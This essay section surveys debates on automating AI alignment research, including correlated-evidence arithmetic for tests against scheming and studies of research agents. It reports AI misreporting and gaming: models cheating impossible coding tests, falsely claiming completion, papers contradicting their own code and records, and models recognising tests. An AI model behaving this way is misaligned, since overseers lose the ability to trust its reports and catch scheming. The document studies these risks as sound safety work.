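In November 2026, Cotton-Barratt divided the same field into three kinds of work by purpose. Empirical research is designing and running experiments towards a given aim. Conceptual research is working out what to aim for and how to measure it. Direct alignment work is making a particular system more aligned. He compares direct alignment work to engineering and empirical research to science. He wants people to track the three separately, partly because a subtly misaligned AI system could do different amounts of damage in each.

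Direct work includes checking a model's training data, auditing the tasks it learns from and watching it during training. Claude Sonnet 5 did this type of work in August, when it wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. Cotton-Barratt imagines that a model that already cares about being aligned could eventually help decide how training should change it. He compares this to meditation rather than surgery on oneself. The model could use all its abilities to help, but developers would have to be confident that its aims were good enough at the start. Carlsmith's condition about scheming is therefore at least as important for this kind of work as for research.

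Carlsmith and Cotton-Barratt agree that conceptual research is harder to automate because it lacks a clear signal of success. They disagree about how far automated empirical research will get without conceptual research. Carlsmith counts inventing new tests of debate or other oversight methods as empirical work, provided that experiments can then evaluate them. His automated empirical researchers would therefore help make it possible to automate conceptual research. Cotton-Barratt thinks agents can run such experiments once somebody has decided what to measure, but he considers that decision conceptual work. If so, step 2 of Carlsmith's plan already needs some of the ability that step 3 is supposed to produce.

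The August experiment fits Cotton-Barratt's division better, because the agents relied on people to choose the benchmarks. In a discussion of research strategy, Africa similarly argues that AI systems can suggest formal definitions but can't yet judge whether a definition captures the right concern. He would stop funding people to implement research and spend the money on senior researchers with good judgement.

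Cotton-Barratt would leave empirical automation to capabilities researchers and prepare good things for empirical agents to measure. He also thinks it is probably worth speeding up conceptual automation, even though it could contribute to dangerous technologies. Carlsmith doesn't say how much effort each kind of work should get. He worries less about speeding up capabilities, because companies already spend so much on them that safety researchers would add little. Both would let developers use empirical agents heavily once they exist. In practice, they disagree about what to build before then. Cotton-Barratt's advice seems better, because companies have much less reason to build good measures of alignment than good coding agents.

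### Would companies use AI for alignment?

All of this assumes that companies will give their AI researchers alignment problems to work on. Critics of bootstrapping plans point out that AI companies already employ many human researchers, and only a small minority of them work on alignment. A company that gets human-level AI systems may divide the systems' work in the same way. Its nearest competitor will probably be only months behind, so the company will still have a reason to put capabilities first.

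Companies could answer that their present models aren't dangerous enough to justify a different split, and that they will change it as the danger grows. Critics reply that a company that plans to put safety first later should show this now. The record gives the critics some support. OpenAI reportedly never gave its Superalignment team the computing power it had promised, and when it restricted work on GPT-6 Astra, most of the freed computing power went to other models. Anthropic's 6% share of computing power for safety is weaker evidence, because that share is a poor measure of effort.

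Spending a small share of a company's resources on alignment might still be enough. If the share stays at 5%, the AI systems doing that work will become more capable along with the models they study. Automation could even speed up alignment research more than capabilities research, which more often has to wait for chips. Suppose this waiting takes up half of a capabilities project but only a fifth of an alignment project, and AI makes everything else ten times faster. Capabilities research would then go about 1.8 times as fast as before, and alignment research about 3.6 times as fast. The advantage would shrink if alignment experiments became longer or if people still had to judge every result.

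The people who decide how to divide the work also have money at stake. After moving to Anthropic, Carlsmith wrote that employees who own shares lose money if they choose safety over commercial success, and could lose a lot if the company dropped out of the AI race. He considered refusing shares but planned to accept them for the time being, partly so he could donate, and to reconsider later. He also noted that employees without shares may still avoid causing trouble to protect their salaries.

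Outsiders could check the critics' prediction if companies published how much of their AI agents' working time goes to alignment. OpenAI's September figures did not include this.

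## The UK AI Security Institute's case that errors will go unnoticed

A company that gives its AI agents alignment problems to work on could still deploy a dangerous model, even if none of the agents is scheming. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that the agents could honestly produce research that convinces both people and other agents but is wrong. They have doubts about oversight methods, which three of the four have worked on themselves. Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving worked on the debate safety case, and Irving was one of the inventors of debate.

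The UK AI Security Institute is mainly concerned with the overall safety assessment, which is the estimated probability that the next model is not scheming. This could be a formal safety case, a risk report or one person's judgement. A company wants the estimated risk to be low, but it also needs the estimate to be calibrated. If it assigned a 1% risk to each of 100 models, about one of them should turn out to be scheming. If the next model will also do alignment research, the company must estimate whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to assess the model after it.

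### Where human judgement fails

A hard-to-supervise fuzzy task has no clear criteria for success, and people's judgements of the results are systematically flawed. Examples include deciding what an honesty test shows about a model's real-world behaviour, combining evidence from studies that could share the same mistake, and choosing which research to pursue.

Work that looks crisp can also contain these tasks. For example, an agent that tries to provoke misbehaviour in a model has to decide which behaviour to look for, how to build the scenario and what counts as a failure. Each decision is small, but a bad one can make the experiment useless as evidence.

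Bowkis and colleagues use the history of physics to show how wrong experts can be. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, although they had little evidence for it. They gave it up only after an experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. Carlsmith is more optimistic about empirical alignment research because people have a good record of evaluating normal science. Both views can fit the history, since physicists were often wrong but corrected their mistakes over decades. But a safety assessment has to be right when a company uses it, because deploying a misaligned model could do irreversible harm before anyone finds the mistake.

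### Why AI errors may be harder to see

Current models make many errors that people can catch. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. For several reasons, Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors to become harder to catch than they are now, and harder to catch than errors in human research.

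One reason is that training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. Suppose a model's papers contain 80 errors that reviewers would notice and 20 that they wouldn't. If training removes 90% of the noticeable errors and none of the others, 28 remain. The papers have 72% fewer errors, but reviewers would miss 71% of the remaining ones, up from 20%.

Agents may also make mistakes that no person would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. Models can also recognise who wrote a text from subtle clues, so wording that looks ordinary to a reviewer could reveal to the model that it is being tested.

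Agents can also write papers much faster than people can read them, which puts pressure on reviewers to hurry. Many of those papers will come from copies of the same model, with the same training data and blind spots. Some solutions for very capable models may depend on concepts that people can't understand.

If agents start inventing their own measures of alignment, a flaw in one measure will affect every study that uses it. People currently choose most of these measures, as they did in Anthropic's two experiments.

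The point about training has the most support, because models in the reward-model and debate experiments learned to exploit their judges. Bowkis and colleagues mostly offer plausible examples for the other reasons. Nobody seems to have measured whether reviewers miss more errors in AI-written alignment papers than in human-written ones.

### Ten tests that share an assumption

An assessment can be badly wrong even if every study in it is right. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next model isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. If the theory is wrong, none of the ten papers supports that conclusion.

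Some invented numbers show how much this matters. A safe model passes each of ten tests 90% of the time. A scheming model passes each test only 30% of the time if a shared assumption holds, such as that models can't recognise the tests. If the assumption fails, the scheming model passes 90% of the time, just like a safe one. Let q be the probability that the assumption fails, here 10%. The chances of passing all n tests are then:

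- **Safe model:** 0.9ⁿ
- **Scheming model:** (1 − q) × 0.3ⁿ + q × 0.9ⁿ

For ten tests these come to 34.9% and 3.49%. If scheming and safety seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that a model with ten passes is scheming is 3.49 / (3.49 + 34.9), or about 9%.

Someone who overlooks the shared assumption would calculate that a scheming model has a 36% chance of passing each test (0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 90%). Treating the tests as independent, they would put its chance of passing all ten at 0.36¹⁰, or about 0.004%, and conclude that the chance of scheming is about 0.01%. That estimate is almost 900 times too low, even though all ten results are accurate and the 36% is correct for each test.

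| Tests passed | Chance of scheming | Chance if the tests were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 3 | 12% | 6% |
| 5 | 9.4% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 9.1% | Practically zero |

After about five tests, nearly all the remaining risk comes from the assumption, and further passes can't reveal whether it has failed. Testing the assumption itself would help much more. If researchers could reduce q to 1%, ten passes would leave about a 1% chance of scheming. Ten passes would also leave about a 1% chance if five of the tests relied on one assumption and five on an unrelated one, with each assumption having a 10% chance of failing.

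But somebody has to know about the assumption and estimate q. A commenter on the LessWrong summary by Bowkis and colleagues compares this to the pricing of mortgage investments before 2008. Analysts had used data from years when house prices had only risen to estimate how likely the loans were to fail together. AI researchers could make a similar mistake by relying on experience with earlier models. For example, if the next model learns to manipulate its own training, every study that assumed this was impossible could fail at once.

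Comparing studies in pairs won't always reveal a connection between their errors either. Suppose three papers each have a 50% chance of being wrong, and the number of wrong papers is always odd. If the four possible cases are equally likely, the errors in any two papers look unrelated, but all three papers are wrong 25% of the time, instead of the 12.5% expected if the errors were independent.

A company could reduce the problem by basing its assessment on a few key papers, but if an agent picks them, people have to trust its choice. Safety engineers sometimes map dependencies with Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that record how the probability of one claim depends on others. These help engineers keep track of the dependencies they know about, but don't reveal any they have missed.

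### Why the two remedies are incomplete

Since human ratings of hard-to-supervise tasks repeat the raters' mistakes, Bowkis and colleagues consider two other ways to train agents to do them.

Developers could train agents on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over to harder ones. For example, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, where people can check its predictions, and then design a new experiment to test whether a model is honest. These tasks seem related, because both require an understanding of what makes models behave as they do. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent may learn only to predict the results of flawed tests, and people who can't judge its new experiment wouldn't notice.

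Scalable oversight methods such as debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling can break a hard question into easier ones, but some of those still require judgement. For example, someone might have to judge how relevant an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model is to the next model. Splitting the question still helps if people judge the parts better than the whole, but nobody knows how often they do in alignment research.

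The separate answers also have to be combined correctly. Ten people could each study one of the tests above and correctly report that a scheming model passes it 36% of the time, but multiplying their answers would still give the wrong overall probability. Prover-estimator debate comes closest to solving this problem, because one debater estimates the probability of every combination of subclaims. But ten subclaims have 1,024 combinations, and the estimates would help only if a debater knew what the tests had in common.

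### Compactifying a body of research

Among the projects Bowkis and colleagues propose, the most unusual is what they call compactification:

1. Agents complete a large body of research, perhaps thousands of papers.
2. An agent carries out a few new studies designed to capture what the originals showed.
3. A separate agent reads only the new studies and predicts the conclusions of the originals.
4. Developers score the new studies by the accuracy of these predictions, and can train agents to raise the score.

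People would then read the few new studies and base the safety assessment on them. With fewer studies, there are fewer connections to work out, and researchers could keep up with what the agents had learned. Nobody has to rate the summary, so the idea is practical to use in training.

However, the score rewards reproducing the original conclusions whether or not they are true. A new test that relied on the same assumption as the ten original tests would predict their results very well. People might spot the assumption more easily in one study than in ten, but they would still have to look for it. The agent that makes the predictions might also guess many conclusions without reading anything, so researchers should subtract from the score what it can predict unaided.

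Bowkis and colleagues also propose a more direct way to measure the problem, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a set of papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. They also suggest testing whether agents can forecast events that depend on each other. Researchers could give agents the notes and code from a completed project and compare how well agents and people continue the research.

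Better tools for reviewers might help too. A commenter on LessWrong has been building an interface that shows which studies share a dataset or an assumption, so that a reviewer who finds a fault in one can see which others it affects. So far, the commenter hasn't found a version useful enough to replace their normal way of working with agents.

### Agents with open-ended questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on research where progress isn't measured by a score. They took the main questions from two unpublished papers submitted to the NeurIPS conference. One paper, partly from the UK AI Security Institute, was about the personas language models adopt. The other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables is given data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six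 days, $3,000 worth of model use and its own GPUs to write a paper. An author of the original paper graded the result.

The agents handled all the engineering. They debugged rented GPUs, ran hundreds of experiments and compiled finished papers, while people fixed one software bug, extended the deadline and asked for clearer writing. The graders still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

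The agents started with sensible ideas but abandoned them after small, weak experiments. The one studying personas had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other discarded six approaches within 14 hours. With 110 hours left, it had given up on building the detector, and it then argued that none could exist, which its grader called "a huge leap". Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

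The agents also asked AI reviewers for comments. Their own reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the criticisms that the human graders later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Because both papers were bad, the negative reviews don't show whether the reviewer would have recognised a good one.

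These results support the claim that agents are much weaker at fuzzy tasks than at crisp ones. The graders noticed the errors easily, so the results don't show that errors go unnoticed. But the graders had spent months on the same questions, an advantage that people reviewing thousands of AI-written alignment papers won't have.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into a runaway superintelligence. They repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex software and saw similar failures, although this agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days.

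A larger study from October tested newer models. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, asked ten scientists, most of them connected with US national laboratories, for unpublished follow-ups to their own papers in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. The scientists listed the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet, and nine agents each attempted all 15 projects. None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed at least one item on an honesty check. In 90 papers the text didn't match the code, and in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the agent's records.

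One failure resembles the problem of correlated evidence. Claude Fable 5 left four planned experiments out of the program that launched its runs. It then built a checker from that program's list, and the checker reported that all 41 runs were complete. The checker could not have found the four missing experiments because they weren't on the list.

Newer models did much better on honesty. GPT-6 Astra passed the whole check on 11 of its 15 papers and Claude Opus 5.5 on four, while Claude Opus 4.8 never passed. This may be real progress, but Astra also graded every paper. Lee and colleagues had it grade each one four times, which reduces random errors but doesn't help with problems that Astra misses both when writing and when grading. The check was strict, and some published human papers would probably fail at least one item. Alignment reviewers would usually have less to check a paper against,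 since few alignment questions come with an expert's list of conditions.

### How well the replies work

Human researchers also share assumptions and misjudge evidence. Bowkis and colleagues accept this and expect safety assessments to contain undetected errors whoever does the research. The lack of safe feedback, which *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* also emphasises, affects people too. So keeping AI out of alignment research wouldn't make the assessments reliable. But AI errors could still be worse than human ones, depending on how strong the effects described above turn out to be.

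A commenter on LessWrong added that people know AI research is unreliable and will trust it less, so millions of AI papers might change people's minds only as much as thousands of human ones. On this view, the main problem with automation is weak evidence rather than false confidence. Someone who always counted four AI results as one would be right in the ten-test example, where ten passes are worth only about two and a half independent ones. But 1,000 passes would also be worth only about two and a half, and the same person would count them as 250 and be far too confident. A general discount helps, but people still need to know what the studies have in common.

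Small steps between models are a better defence. If the next model differs only slightly from one that has behaved well, developers can reasonably start out less suspicious of it. Ten passes reduce the odds of scheming by a factor of ten, so a 1% chance beforehand becomes about 0.1%. People may also catch a failure while the model is still too weak to do serious damage.

This works only if the reason for starting at 1% doesn't depend on the same assumption as the tests. Small steps also require more assessments, and a hundred steps with a 0.1% risk each carry a total risk of nearly 10% if the risks are independent. A small overall improvement could also include one new ability, such as recognising tests, that makes many old results irrelevant. Small steps therefore limit the damage best early on, when developers can still recover from a mistake.

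Chen and colleagues proposed scored tasks as a way around the problem. In their August experiment, agents worked on failures that benchmarks already measure. The approach succeeded on those tasks, since people didn't have to judge 1,601 methods one by one and a confident description couldn't raise a method's score. But the team still had to judge the benchmarks, and manually inspected about 25 questions and 25 model answers for each candidate benchmark. The researchers accept that their results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise.

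Part of the vague judgement about whether testing was broad enough could become a number. A commenter who works on verifying robots and other physical AI suggests listing the situations that matter, measuring how many of them the tests have covered, and continually searching for kinds of situation missing from the list. The commenter concedes that this doesn't solve the problem of combining correlated evidence or show whether a proxy is relevant to alignment, and thinks the hardest cases will be those where a model behaves differently because someone is measuring it.
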